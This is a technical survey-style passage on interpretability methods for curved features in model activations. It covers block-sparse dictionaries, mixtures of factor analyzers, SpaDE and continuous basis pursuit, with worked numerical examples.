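The individual coordinates of a block have no meaning by themselves. Let $Q$ be any rotation or reflection of the $b$ coordinates. Replacing $z_g$ with $Qz_g$, $D_g$ with $D_g Q^\top$, and the encoder's matrix and offset with $QE_g$ and $Qc_g$ gives

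$$(D_g Q^\top)(Q z_g) = D_g z_g, \qquad \|Q z_g\|_2 = \|z_g\|_2 .$$

Rotating the axes within a block's subspace doesn't change the reconstruction, the ranking or any of the penalties in the table. For example, block A's contribution could be $(3, -4)$ in one set of axes and $(5, 0)$ in another, and its norm is 5 in both. Two training runs could therefore find the same subspace but give different values for every coordinate. Other changes of basis, such as stretching one axis, would alter the norm and could change which blocks are selected.

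SASA's implementation departs slightly from this symmetry because it rescales every decoder column to length one. If a block's directions aren't perpendicular, rotating its axes generally breaks that constraint. But the constraint gives no reason to expect the learned axes to be meaningful.

So Fel and colleagues read two other quantities from a block. The norm $\|z_g\|_2$ indicates how strongly the block is present. To find the position inside the block, they collect its contributions $D_g z_g$ over all the inputs where it is active and run principal component analysis (PCA) on them. PCA finds the perpendicular axes along which the data varies most. If the columns of $V_g$ are these axes, the position is

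$$u_g = V_g^\top D_g z_g .$$

For images, they display the norm as a single-colour heatmap and convert the first three entries of $u_g$ into red, green and blue. Patches of the same colour then have similar positions in the block's subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi apply PCA to a SASA block in GPT-2 that responds to days, months, years and seasons. The four categories occupy different regions of the block, so plotting position shows a distinction that the norm alone would not show.

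PCA orders the axes by variance, and the resulting axes may not match any human concept. On an evenly filled circle, the variance is the same in every direction, so the axes are arbitrary and the angle is the useful quantity. Dalili and Mahdavi point out that finding a subspace doesn't automatically give interpretable coordinates within it, and that their own interpretations often rely on manual inspection.

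A block's norm doesn't always separate presence from position either. It does for a circle centred on the origin, where the norm is the same at every angle. For a filled disk, distance from the centre is part of the position, and a point near the centre has such a small norm that the block may not be selected. Fel and colleagues found a block in DINOv3 whose norm follows the amount of sunlight on an object, so the norm measures more than whether lighting is present.

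### Deriving block sparsity from a prior

Fel and colleagues also derive the rule "use few blocks, but place no limit on the coordinates inside them" from a probability model. Assume that the dictionary is known, that each block has perpendicular unit directions, and that

$$x = \sum_g D_g z_g + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. Each block independently follows a spike-and-slab prior. With probability $1 - q$ its code is exactly zero (the spike), and with probability $q$ the code is a uniformly random point in a ball of radius $R$ (the slab).

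The most probable code minimises the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood. An inactive block adds $-\log(1-q)$ to this quantity. An active block adds $-\log q + \log \mathrm{vol}(B_R)$, where $\mathrm{vol}(B_R)$ is the volume of the ball, and this amount is the same wherever the point lies in the ball. The noise adds $\|x - Dz\|_2^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Multiplying everything by $\sigma^2$ and dropping constants leaves

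$$\min_z \ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)\right).$$

Each active block adds a penalty of $\lambda$, and its coordinates add no further penalty. When the blocks are perpendicular, the optimal solution activates every block whose projection is longer than $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. With $q = 0.01$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $R = 1$ and two-dimensional blocks, $\lambda$ is about 0.057 and the cutoff is about 0.34. The models above also select blocks by norm, but three of them fix the number of active blocks instead of the cutoff.

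When blocks overlap, finding the best set of blocks is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The three BSFs can be seen as different approximations. The vanilla and Grassmannian variants make one pass through the encoder and keep the top $k$ blocks. The Group Lasso variant replaces the count of active blocks with the sum of block norms, which is easier to minimise.

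The formula for $\lambda$ depends on the units of the activations, because it compares the probability of the spike with the density of the slab, and a density depends on units. If we measure the activations in the example in units 100 times larger, $R$ and $\sigma$ become 100 times smaller, the logarithm drops from 5.7 to −3.5, and the formula favors switching blocks on instead of penalizing it. We can remove this dependence by averaging over the possible coordinates of an active block and inferring only which blocks are active. If $R$ is much larger than $\sigma$, this divides the volume by $(2\pi\sigma^2)^{b/2}$, and the logarithm is about 8.5 in any units. It rises to 11.7 for four-dimensional blocks and 14.5 for six-dimensional ones, which supports a remark by Fel and colleagues that a larger block must improve the reconstruction more to justify its extra dimensions.

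The prior describes subspaces better than manifolds. It treats every point in the ball as equally likely, but a circular feature would occupy only a thin ring. It also assumes that blocks activate independently, which is doubtful for language, where topics and grammar make many features appear together. So the derivation explains why to count blocks if features fill subspaces, but it can't show that real features do.

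### When does one block capture a whole feature?

A block with enough directions can hold an entire feature, but training might still divide the feature between several blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA's objective favours a single block in a simple case. There is one feature, which is always present, and its values are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace $V$. Each block has at least $d$ directions, one block is active at a time, and $0 < \lambda < t^2/d$. Then every global minimum of the objective sends almost all inputs to the same block, whose reconstruction map is

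$$D_g E_g = \left(1 - \frac{\lambda d}{2t^2}\right) P_V ,$$

where $P_V$ is the projection onto the subspace. The block finds the right subspace and shrinks everything in it by the same factor, so directions within the feature stay correct.

The proof compares this solution with every way of dividing the sphere between blocks. Points in any region with positive probability vary in all $d$ directions, because a flat slice through the sphere has probability zero. A block therefore needs a map that covers the whole subspace to reconstruct even part of the sphere well. If two blocks divide the sphere, each adds its own nuclear-norm penalty, although one block could reconstruct the whole sphere.

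For a circle of radius 1 with $\lambda = 0.1$, the best single block reproduces each point at 90% of its length. The error contributes 0.01 to the objective and the penalty 0.18, for a total of 0.19. If two blocks divide the circle and use the same map, the best total is 0.36.

The theorem depends on the nuclear-norm penalty, so it doesn't apply to the vanilla or Grassmannian BSF. If reconstruction error is the only loss, two blocks that both span the plane can split the circle between them and still reach zero error.

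Even for SASA, the setting leaves out the important fact that most real features are rare. The error term averages over all inputs, but the penalty on a block is the same however often the block is active. If the feature appears alone on a fraction $p$ of inputs and other blocks handle the rest, the same calculation gives a factor of $1 - \lambda d / (2pt^2)$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, a circle of radius 1 keeps 90% of its length if it appears on one token in 100, but shrinks to nothing if it appears on one in 1,000. A real dictionary would therefore need a very small $\lambda$ to keep its rare features, but a small $\lambda$ also weakens the pressure to use a single block.

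The theorem also concerns the global minimum with unlimited data. Gradient descent on a finite sample may end up somewhere else.

### Several features at once

The theorem's most serious gap is that it doesn't cover superposition. In the three-block example, the activation $(3, -4, 1, 0)$ is the sum of $(3, -4)$ in block A and $(1, 0)$ in block B. If the model can keep two blocks, it selects A and C, because C overlaps with A and so has a norm of 4, while B has a norm of 1. The reconstruction becomes $(5, -6, 2, -2)$, which counts part of A's contribution twice, and the squared error rises from 1 with A alone to 13.

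Block orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm from compressed sensing, reconstructs the activation in this example exactly. It picks A and subtracts A's contribution, which leaves $(0, 0, 1, 0)$. This remainder has a projection of length 1 on B and 0.71 on C, so the algorithm picks B next. An autoencoder has to choose all its blocks in one pass. A free encoder can learn to reduce some of the false responses, but it can't eliminate them in this example. Blocks A and B together span all four dimensions, so a linear encoder that outputs zero for C on every input from A and from B would output zero for C on every input.

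Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that a learned encoder selects the right blocks when several features are active. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested this on synthetic data. They created 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices, and added four features together for each sample. They trained a Grassmannian BSF with 256 three-dimensional blocks and $k = 4$. This setting should be favourable, since the number of active blocks matches the number of active features and each block is large enough for any feature.

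The best block for each feature recovered 77% of the feature's variance on average. Some features consistently ended up in one block, while others were split between two blocks in some training runs but not in others. Every feature had a block to itself in at least one of the ten runs, so none was impossible to capture. Reducing the number of blocks to 128, one per feature, didn't stop the splitting. Raising $k$ to 8 made it much worse, splitting every feature. The sensitivity to $k$ matters for real activations, where nobody knows the correct value. Fel and colleagues report 93% to 97% recovery on very similar data, but they used the best settings from a sweep for each variant.

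The two blocks that share a feature usually cover nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace, and neither is limited to one stretch of the curve, unlike in the tiling seen in SAEs. Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked 83 such pairs through training and found that both blocks start to specialise in the same feature at about the same time and later move apart. They suspect that each block gets reinforced for whatever the other one misses, but say they don't fully understand the process.

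Their proposed remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from the largest norm down and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already accepted. In the three-block example, it would correctly accept A, skip C and accept B. On a harder version of the synthetic data, in which some features tend to appear together, it raised the fraction of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

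Features in real models also spread over several blocks. Most features in DINOv3 and the image-text model CLIP were split, so Jerpelea and Ananthram had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect of removing a feature. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that two of the eight SASA blocks that responded to month names accounted for 67% of the total norm on those tokens. One of the two contains the whole ring of months in calendar order, so a block can capture the complete shape of a feature even when it shares the feature with other blocks.

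## How do mixtures of local linear models represent curved features?

A mixture of local linear models divides activation space into regions and gives each region its own centre and its own few directions. It represents a curved feature as a chain of short flat pieces. The blocks in SASA and the BSFs, by contrast, span subspaces that pass through the origin, and several blocks can be active at once. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applied a classical mixture of local linear models, the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), to language models.

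### From factor analysis to a mixture

Factor analysis explains a long list of measurements with a few hidden factors. It assumes that each activation arises as

$$x = Wz + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi).$$

Each column of $W$ is a loading, the direction in which the activation moves when one factor changes. The matrix $\Psi$ is diagonal, so each dimension has its own independent noise. The model therefore uses the factors to account for variation that several dimensions share, and treats variation confined to one dimension as noise. PCA doesn't separate the two, so one of its axes can align with a single very noisy dimension. As with a block, only the subspace that the loadings span has a definite meaning, not the individual axes.

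One factor analyzer describes a single flat cloud. An MFA first picks a region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then generates

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon .$$

The model describes each region as a Gaussian with centroid $\mu_k$ and covariance $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$, which is wide along the loadings (the columns of $W_k$) and thin in the other directions. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so an unrestricted covariance matrix would need about 8.4 million numbers per region. Shafran and colleagues use ten loadings per region, which need about 41,000 numbers, and all regions share the same $\Psi$.

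Training minimises the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of $B$ activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x_i \mid \mu_k, C_k).$$

The loss has no sparsity penalty. A region lowers the loss by placing high density on the activations near it. Because a density must integrate to one, a region that spreads over more space has a lower density everywhere inside it, so the loss favours regions that fit their data tightly.

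The model comes from a 1996 technical report by Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton, *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*. The EM algorithm alternates between estimating which region produced each point and refitting the regions to those estimates. Shafran and colleagues instead use gradient descent, starting from the centroids of K-means, a simple clustering method. The starting point matters because the loss has many local minima. When they placed the initial centroids at random, training took longer and ended with a worse fit.

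### A region and an offset

Given an activation, Bayes' theorem tells us how likely each region is to have produced it. This probability is the region's responsibility:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)} .$$

The position inside the region is the average value of the factors given $x$,

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1} W_k^\top \Psi^{-1}(x - \mu_k),$$

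and the reconstruction is the weighted sum $\hat x = \sum_k R_k(x)\,(\mu_k + W_k \hat z_k)$.

The region with the highest responsibility for a point need not have the nearest centroid. Suppose two equally common regions in a plane have centroids $(0, 0)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$, the same single loading $(1, 0)$, and noise with variance 0.01 in each dimension. The point $(1.5, 0)$ is three times closer to the second centroid. But it lies on the first region's line, and its distance of 0.5 from the second region's line is five standard deviations of noise. The first region is therefore about 88,000 times more likely to have generated the point. It reconstructs the point as $(1.485, 0)$, which falls slightly short because the model attributes a little of the displacement to noise.

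When one region has nearly all the responsibility, the activation splits into a centroid and an offset. Shafran and colleagues intervene by moving the activation some fraction of the way towards the centroid, which is a location, or by adding the offset, which is a displacement. In one Llama region, moving towards the centroid made words for genres such as "thriller" and "sitcom" more likely, while individual loadings did the same for words related to fantasy, television or detective stories.

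An MFA is a block dictionary with one active block, as Fel and colleagues point out, except that each block also has a centre.

### The circle again

Local linear pieces can fit a circle more closely than the same number of rays from the origin. On a circle of radius 1 with twelve evenly spaced tangent lines, the worst point is 15 degrees from the nearest point of contact, and its distance from that tangent line is $1 - \cos 15° \approx 0.034$, or 3.4% of the radius. With twelve evenly spaced rays from the origin, the largest error is $\sin 15°$, or 26% of the radius.

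In general, the error with $N$ tangent lines is

$$1 - \cos(\pi/N) \approx \frac{\pi^2}{2N^2},$$

so doubling the number of pieces divides the error by four. With rays it only halves the error.

| Worst error | Rays needed | Tangent lines needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63 | 10 |
| 1% | 315 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 3,142 | 71 |

An MFA would do slightly better than this. If each region covers a 30-degree arc, its centroid is the average of that arc, which lies just inside the circle at a radius of 0.989. Moving the line inwards to this radius spreads the error more evenly and reduces the worst case to about 2.3%.

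A two-dimensional block is still better for the circle, which it reproduces exactly. Local pieces are more useful when a feature has few intrinsic coordinates but spans many dimensions. The closed curve from the first section, with coordinates up to $\cos 10\theta$ and $\sin 10\theta$, needs a twenty-dimensional block. About 70 line segments follow it to within 5% of its radius. The segments take more vectors to store than the block, but each point needs only a region label and one coordinate instead of twenty coordinates. The saving is smaller for surfaces, because the number of flat pieces grows like $1/\varepsilon$ as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, compared with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for a curve.

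### Coordinates that continue from one piece to the next

An MFA has no coordinate that runs all the way around the circle. Each region has its own coordinate, with zero at that region's centroid. The sign of a loading is arbitrary, so increasing the coordinate might mean moving clockwise in one region and anticlockwise in the next. With two or more loadings per region, the axes can also be rotated by any angle.

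*Global Coordination of Local Linear Models* (Sam Roweis, Lawrence Saul and Geoffrey Hinton, 2001) adds a term to the likelihood that favours agreement between neighbouring regions on a shared set of coordinates. A point that two regions could both explain should then have about the same global position whichever region we use. The MFA of Shafran and colleagues has no such term.

Another approach replaces the flat pieces with anchor points. In *Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding* (2009), Kai Yu, Tong Zhang and Yihong Gong write each data point as a combination of nearby anchors, with weights that add up to one. With twelve anchors on the circle, combining the two nearest ones gives a point on the straight line between them, and the worst error is again 3.4%. The weights change gradually as the point moves, and neighbouring segments share an anchor, so the reconstruction doesn't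 jump at the boundaries. Yu, Zhang and Gong showed that a smooth function on the manifold is approximately linear in these weights, with an error that shrinks as the anchors get closer together.

K-Deep Simplex, which Abiy Tasissa, Pranay Tankala and colleagues published in 2023, turns this idea into dictionary learning. It requires the weights to be nonnegative as well as to add up to one, and it penalises distant anchors with the term

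$$\sum_i z_i\,\|x - w_i\|_2^2 ,$$

where $w_i$ is an anchor and $z_i$ its weight. Suppose there are anchors at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the data point is 1.5. An equal mixture of 1 and 2 reproduces it exactly, and so does an equal mixture of 0 and 3. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The distance penalty is 0.25 for the first pair and 2.25 for the second. Fixing the sum of the weights also prevents the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

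### SpaDE and the projection view

Hindupur and colleagues built these ideas into an SAE called SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, which is a point in activation space, and the encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d), \qquad d_i = \|x - w_i\|_2^2 .$$

Sparsemax adds the same number to every entry and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the final entries sum to one. Suppose three prototypes are at squared distances 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. With $\lambda = 2$, the inputs to sparsemax are −0.2, −0.6 and −2. Adding 0.9 gives 0.7, 0.3 and −1.1, so the code is $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$. With $\lambda = 5$, the code becomes $(1, 0, 0)$. Training adjusts $\lambda$ along with the prototypes, and the loss includes the distance penalty from K-Deep Simplex.

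SpaDE's encoder is piecewise linear even though its formula contains squared distances, because the term $\|x\|_2^2$ appears in every distance and doesn't affect the result. For any fixed set of active latents, SpaDE behaves like a ReLU encoder that measures directions from the average of the active prototypes. This average acts as a local origin, much like that of a region in an MFA.

SpaDE came out of a more general analysis of encoders. Hindupur and colleagues observe that many SAEs compute a list of numbers from the activation and then project it onto a permitted set, replacing it with the nearest list in that set. The permitted set limits which regions of activation space can switch a latent on.

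| Encoder | Permitted codes | Region where one latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Nonnegative | A half-space |
| TopK | Nonnegative, at most $k$ nonzero | A union of pyramids with a common tip |
| SpaDE | Nonnegative, summing to one | A union of polytopes around the prototype |

The block ranking in SASA and two of the BSFs fits the same scheme, with "at most $k$ nonzero blocks" as the permitted set. Training can move and reshape a latent's region only within the limits in the last column, so a ReLU latent cannot isolate a concept surrounded by other concepts.

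Hindupur and colleagues tested this case with six clusters in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternating between distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The three inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so no straight line separates an inner cluster from everything else. They used F1 to score how well individual latents detected one inner cluster and one outer cluster. F1 falls with false alarms and misses, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best ReLU latent for the outer cluster scored 1, but the best for the inner cluster scored no more than 0.5. For each of the two clusters, SpaDE had a latent that scored 1.

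SpaDE can also vary the number of active latents. In a second experiment, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, one setting of SpaDE used nearly as many latents per cluster as the cluster had dimensions. In the vision model DINOv2, tested on images from ten classes, SpaDE had perfect detectors for four of them.

In the cluster experiments, each data point belonged to exactly one cluster, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts. A distance-based method has an easier task when only one concept affects each activation. Working without that advantage may partly explain why SpaDE reconstructs a language model's activations less well. When Bhalla and colleagues trained SpaDE and an MFA on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance and the MFA about 55%, compared with at least 84% for the direction-based SAEs.

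### Choosing one region or adding several features

The main objection to mixtures is that they treat each activation as coming from one region, whereas in superposition an activation is the sum of several features. A mixture's responsibilities are the probabilities that each region produced the activation, so they sum to one and don't measure feature strengths. Responsibilities of 0.5 for two regions mean that the two are equally likely to have produced the activation, not that both are present.

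Suppose one feature contributes $(1, 0)$ and another contributes $(0, 1)$. When both are present, the activation is $(1, 1)$. The closest a weighted average of the two contributions can get is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is half as long. Fel and colleagues make this argument geometrically by noting that the points an MFA can generate, apart from noise, lie in the union of its regions' flat pieces, while an additive mixture of manifolds fills the sum of those manifolds.

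An MFA can still represent $(1, 1)$ by giving that combination its own region, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If two independent features need $m$ and $n$ local pieces, a mixture needs up to $m \times n$ regions, one for each pairing, whereas a model that adds its pieces needs only $m + n$ pieces. Two circles with twelve pieces each would need up to 144 regions or 24 pieces. With 100 such circles, any three of which can be active together, there are about 279 million combinations but only 1,200 pieces. The largest MFAs of Shafran and colleagues have 32,000 regions.

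These figures are upper limits, because a region with enough loadings can hold more than one feature. Two circles span at most four dimensions, so one region with ten loadings could contain both. Features that rarely occur together also produce fewer combinations. The count becomes a problem when the features that can appear outnumber the available loadings, as in superposition. An MFA must then use different regions for different sets of active features, or treat the weaker features as noise.

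Even with unlimited regions, the model would not separate the features. Bhalla and colleagues prove this for methods based on reference points, such as SpaDE. Suppose two features lie in perpendicular subspaces, and each reference point is within $\varepsilon$ of some sum of the two. If the second feature always has length at least $\delta$, every reference point is at least $\delta - \varepsilon$ away from the first feature's manifold. With $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that distance is at least 0.95. Each point represents a particular combination, such as "Tuesday, in French", and none represents Tuesday alone. The proof requires the second feature to be present in every activation. If it is sometimes absent, some reference points can lie on the first manifold, although the rest still represent combinations.

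Bhalla and colleagues note that older methods for manifold learning and subspace clustering generally make this assumption too, assigning each data point to a single manifold or subspace. That is reasonable for photographs that each show one object, but a token in a sentence has a meaning, a grammatical role and a language at the same time.

### Can neighbouring regions be joined?

Shafran and colleagues assume that a concept can span several regions, so they connect regions whose centroids are close together and look for concepts shared across the group. For example, one region might respond to happiness and another to surprise, while the group covers emotions. To test this more widely, they took 670 regions from MFAs with 8,000 regions each, found each region's three nearest neighbours, and asked a language model how many of them shared its theme. At least one neighbour did for 61% of the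 regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%.

A mixture breaks a single curved feature into pieces, but joining nearby pieces recovers each manifold as a separate connected group if each activation contains only one feature and the manifolds are far enough apart. Bhalla and colleagues give conditions for this in the case of reference points. A concept that spans many regions is therefore not necessarily lost, though 39% of the regions in the test had no neighbour with the same theme.

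Joining regions into a graph doesn't solve the problem of combinations. Distance between centroids depends on every feature that differs between them, and the largest differences dominate. Suppose that changing the language moves an activation by 5 units and changing the weekday moves it by at most 2. The nearest neighbours of "Tuesday, in French" will be other French weekdays, and "Tuesday, in English" will be in a different neighbourhood. The graph could show a ring of weekdays in each language, but it wouldn't show that both rings represent the same feature. Changing the language while keeping the day would require a map from one ring to the other, which neither the regions nor the graph provides.

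A sum of pieces provides this map automatically, since one piece can change while the others stay fixed. Fel and colleagues found that adding together several of the subspaces an MFA learns greatly improved its recovery of synthetic features. They describe this as a heuristic, since the MFA was still trained on the assumption that only one region is active. To avoid this inconsistency, they suggest that future work could use a probability model of the same family that allows several active regions from the start.

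## Can a latent be a position on a curved surface?

A latent can be a position on a curved surface if the decoder uses a curved map to turn a few coordinates into a vector. The additive mixture of manifolds already contains such maps. Fel and colleagues write each manifold as the image of a map $\gamma_i$, which takes a position on an abstract shape, such as an angle on a circle, to a point in activation space. A block learns only the flat span of that image, and a mixture of local linear models breaks it into pieces. A coordinate-parameterised latent would learn the map itself:

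$$\hat x = \sum_i a_i\,\gamma_i(\theta_i), \qquad a_i \ge 0 .$$

The strength $a_i$ is zero for most latents. The coordinates $\theta_i$ are one number for a curve and two for a surface. For a circle in the plane of two perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$, the latent contributes

$$a(\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v).$$

### How does this differ from a free block?

If the strength can take any nonnegative value, this formula describes every point in the plane, because $a$ and $\theta$ are polar coordinates. A free two-dimensional block reaches the same points. The two designs differ once the strength is restricted, for instance to 1 whenever the feature is present. The latent then allows only points on the circle, while the block also allows points inside and outside it.

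Suppose other features happen to leave $(0.6, 0.3)$ in the plane. The block reproduces this point exactly. The closest a circle latent with strength 1 can get is $(0.89, 0.45)$, an error of 0.33. If the feature has a fixed strength, that error is useful because it shows that the point doesn't belong to the circle. If the network varies the strength, the restriction just makes the reconstruction worse.

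For shapes that wind through more dimensions, a curved map needs fewer numbers than a block, even with a free strength. For a helix, the map needs two numbers, a coordinate and a strength, while a block needs three. For the closed curve from the first section, with coordinates up to $\cos 10\theta$ and $\sin 10\theta$, the map needs two numbers instead of twenty. For a sphere around the origin, both need three, because the map uses two coordinates and a strength.

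A free strength can also make the position ambiguous. For example, a torus centered at the origin might have an outer edge of radius 3 and an inner edge of radius 1. The point $(3, 0, 0)$ can then be reconstructed perfectly either as a point on the outer edge at strength 1 or as the inner-edge point $(1, 0, 0)$ at strength 3.

### Why one number can't describe a circle

A single number that varies continuously around a circle can't distinguish every point on it. Suppose an encoder assigns the number $f(\theta)$ to the point at angle $\theta$, and let $g(\theta) = f(\theta) - f(\theta + 180°)$. Going halfway round the circle flips the sign of $g$, so if $f$ is continuous, $g$ must be zero somewhere, and there two opposite points have the same number. Using the angle itself gives every point a different number, but that number drops from almost 360° to 0° at one point on the circle. The points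 at 359° and 1° are neighbours, yet the average of their angles is 180°, on the far side of the circle.

One way to avoid this is to output two numbers and divide both by the length of the vector they form, which gives $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The code then changes smoothly around the whole circle. But it is undefined when both numbers are zero, and near that point a little noise can move the position to any point on the circle.

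*Riemannian Generative Decoder* (2025) has no encoder. It gives each data point its own latent on a manifold that the researcher chooses, and trains these latents together with the decoder. Each update moves a latent along the surface and then maps it back onto the manifold. A new data point needs its own optimisation, which would take a lot of compute at the scale of SAE training (Dalili and Mahdavi used 300 million tokens for GPT-2). The method also places each data point on one manifold, so it doesn't represent a data point as a sum of points on several manifolds.

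### Finding the position

Once we know which blocks are active, finding the best coordinates for a free block is an ordinary least-squares problem, which has no false minima. With a curved map, the error is generally not convex in $\theta$. A circle causes little trouble because its error has a single valley. Now add a faster oscillation:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 5\theta, \sin 5\theta).$$

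If the true position is 0° and the strength is 1, the squared error at $\theta$ is $2 - \cos\theta - \cos 5\theta$, which has five local minima. Gradient descent from 80° stops near 70°, where the error is 67% of the activation's squared length, although the error at 0° is zero. When several such features are active, their false minima can combine.

During training, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is proportional to the strength $a$, so it is zero when the latent is inactive and can't correct the latent's position on its curve.

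### Choosing the shape

The designer also has to choose each manifold's dimension and topology, or the model has to learn them. Learning the dimension is hard even for flat blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained a featurizer with 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks on synthetic features, hoping that each feature would be captured by a block of the right dimension. The three-dimensional blocks tended to have larger norms, so they ranked highest and absorbed most of the straight features. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's dimension favoured the one-dimensional blocks instead. Two other selection rules also failed.

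A correct assignment would have given a lower loss, so the objective wasn't the problem. Gradient descent didn't reach that assignment because features settled into blocks early in training, and moving one to another block would have raised the loss for a long time. A curved latent might get stuck in the wrong shape in the same way.

In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues report more success at estimating dimension with a hybrid of an SAE and a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder that learns a distribution over codes). They also tested the hybrid on language model activations. Their theory covers data in which each point lies on one of several manifolds, but superposition produces activations that are sums of points from different manifolds.

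The correct dimension doesn't determine the topology, since a circle and a line segment are both one-dimensional. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* uses labelled examples to compare candidate shapes for a feature. In its case study of temporal reasoning, different features formed circles, lines and clusters. A dictionary made entirely of circles would therefore be wrong for some features, even among those related to time.

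### Continuous basis pursuit

Signal processing has a good solution when the curves are already known. Ekanadham, Tranchina and Simoncelli (2011), in *Recovery of Sparse Translation-Invariant Signals With Continuous Basis Pursuit*, consider a signal made of a few waveforms that can each occur at any time. The shifted copies of each waveform lie on a curve whose coordinate is the time shift $\tau$. An ordinary dictionary stores copies spaced $\Delta$ apart, so it may need several of them to represent a waveform that falls between two. Continuous basis pursuit adds auxiliary vectors that interpolate between the copies.

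The polar version replaces each short stretch of the curve with an arc. It takes the copies at shifts $-\Delta/2$, $0$ and $\Delta/2$ and draws the circle through them, with centre $m$ and radius $r$. The unit vector $u$ points from the centre to the middle copy, $v$ is perpendicular to it in the plane of the circle, and $\varphi$ is the angle from the middle copy to either end. The waveform at shift $\tau$ is then

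$$f_\tau \approx m + r\cos\!\left(\frac{2\varphi\tau}{\Delta}\right)u + r\sin\!\left(\frac{2\varphi\tau}{\Delta}\right)v .$$

If the waveform has strength $a$, its code is $a$ for the centre, $p = ar\cos(2\varphi\tau/\Delta)$ for $u$ and $q = ar\sin(2\varphi\tau/\Delta)$ for $v$. For a signal $y$ and stretches numbered by $j$, the method solves

$$\min \ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|y - \sum_j (a_j m_j + p_j u_j + q_j v_j)\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

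subject to

$$a_j \ge 0, \qquad p_j^2 + q_j^2 \le r_j^2 a_j^2, \qquad r_j a_j \cos\varphi_j \le p_j \le r_j a_j .$$

Points on the arc satisfy $p^2 + q^2 = r^2a^2$, but that condition isn't convex. Replacing the equals sign with $\le$ makes the problem convex, so every local minimum is global, but it also lets the code describe points slightly inside the arc. The penalty applies only to the strengths, so it encourages the code to use few waveforms without favouring any position along the curve. The angle of $(p, q)$ gives the time shift.

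Halving the spacing divides the error by about eight, whereas with tangent lines it divides the error by about four. In a test on sparse deconvolution, where the task is to recover the times and strengths of the waveforms, Ekanadham and colleagues used a smaller dictionary than the standard method and got much sparser solutions with no loss of accuracy. Unlike a mixture of factor analyzers, continuous basis pursuit can add several local pieces together.

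The arcs fit well partly because shifting a waveform doesn't change its norm, and equal shifts move it equal distances. A curve in activation space may have neither property. *Compressive Parameter Estimation for Sparse Translation-Invariant Signals Using Polar Interpolation* extends the method to allow for a mismatch between the curve and its arcs. But continuous basis pursuit assumes the waveforms are known, while an SAE has to learn its dictionary.

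Ordinary SAE latents can also interpolate. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The model's representation of the count lies on a curve, and ten features reconstruct 150 points along it quite accurately, with two or three neighbouring features active at a time. The reconstructed curve has slight kinks near the feature directions, as a spline would. The relative strengths of neighbouring features therefore encode the position, but a researcher still has to discover that the ten features describe the same curve.

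### Learning a pattern and its transformations

Vural and Frossard (2011), in *Learning Smooth Pattern Transformation Manifolds*, learn the curved surface as well as the positions on it. They start with images that show the same pattern after different amounts of rotation, shifting and scaling. If $U_\lambda(p)$ is pattern $p$ after the transformation with parameters $\lambda$, the goal is to minimise

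$$E = \sum_i \|u_i - U_{\lambda_i}(p)\|_2^2$$

over the pattern and over a separate $\lambda_i$ for each image $u_i$. All the transformed versions of $p$ form the manifold, and $\lambda_i$ is the image's position on it.

The two sets of unknowns depend on each other, since changing the pattern moves the whole manifold and so changes the best position for every image. Vural and Frossard therefore build the pattern greedily from smooth elementary shapes, such as stretched and rotated Gaussian bumps. For each new shape, they approximate the error as the difference of two convex functions, so that a specialised solver can find a good starting point. They then refine the shape by gradient descent, treating the manifold as flat around each image.

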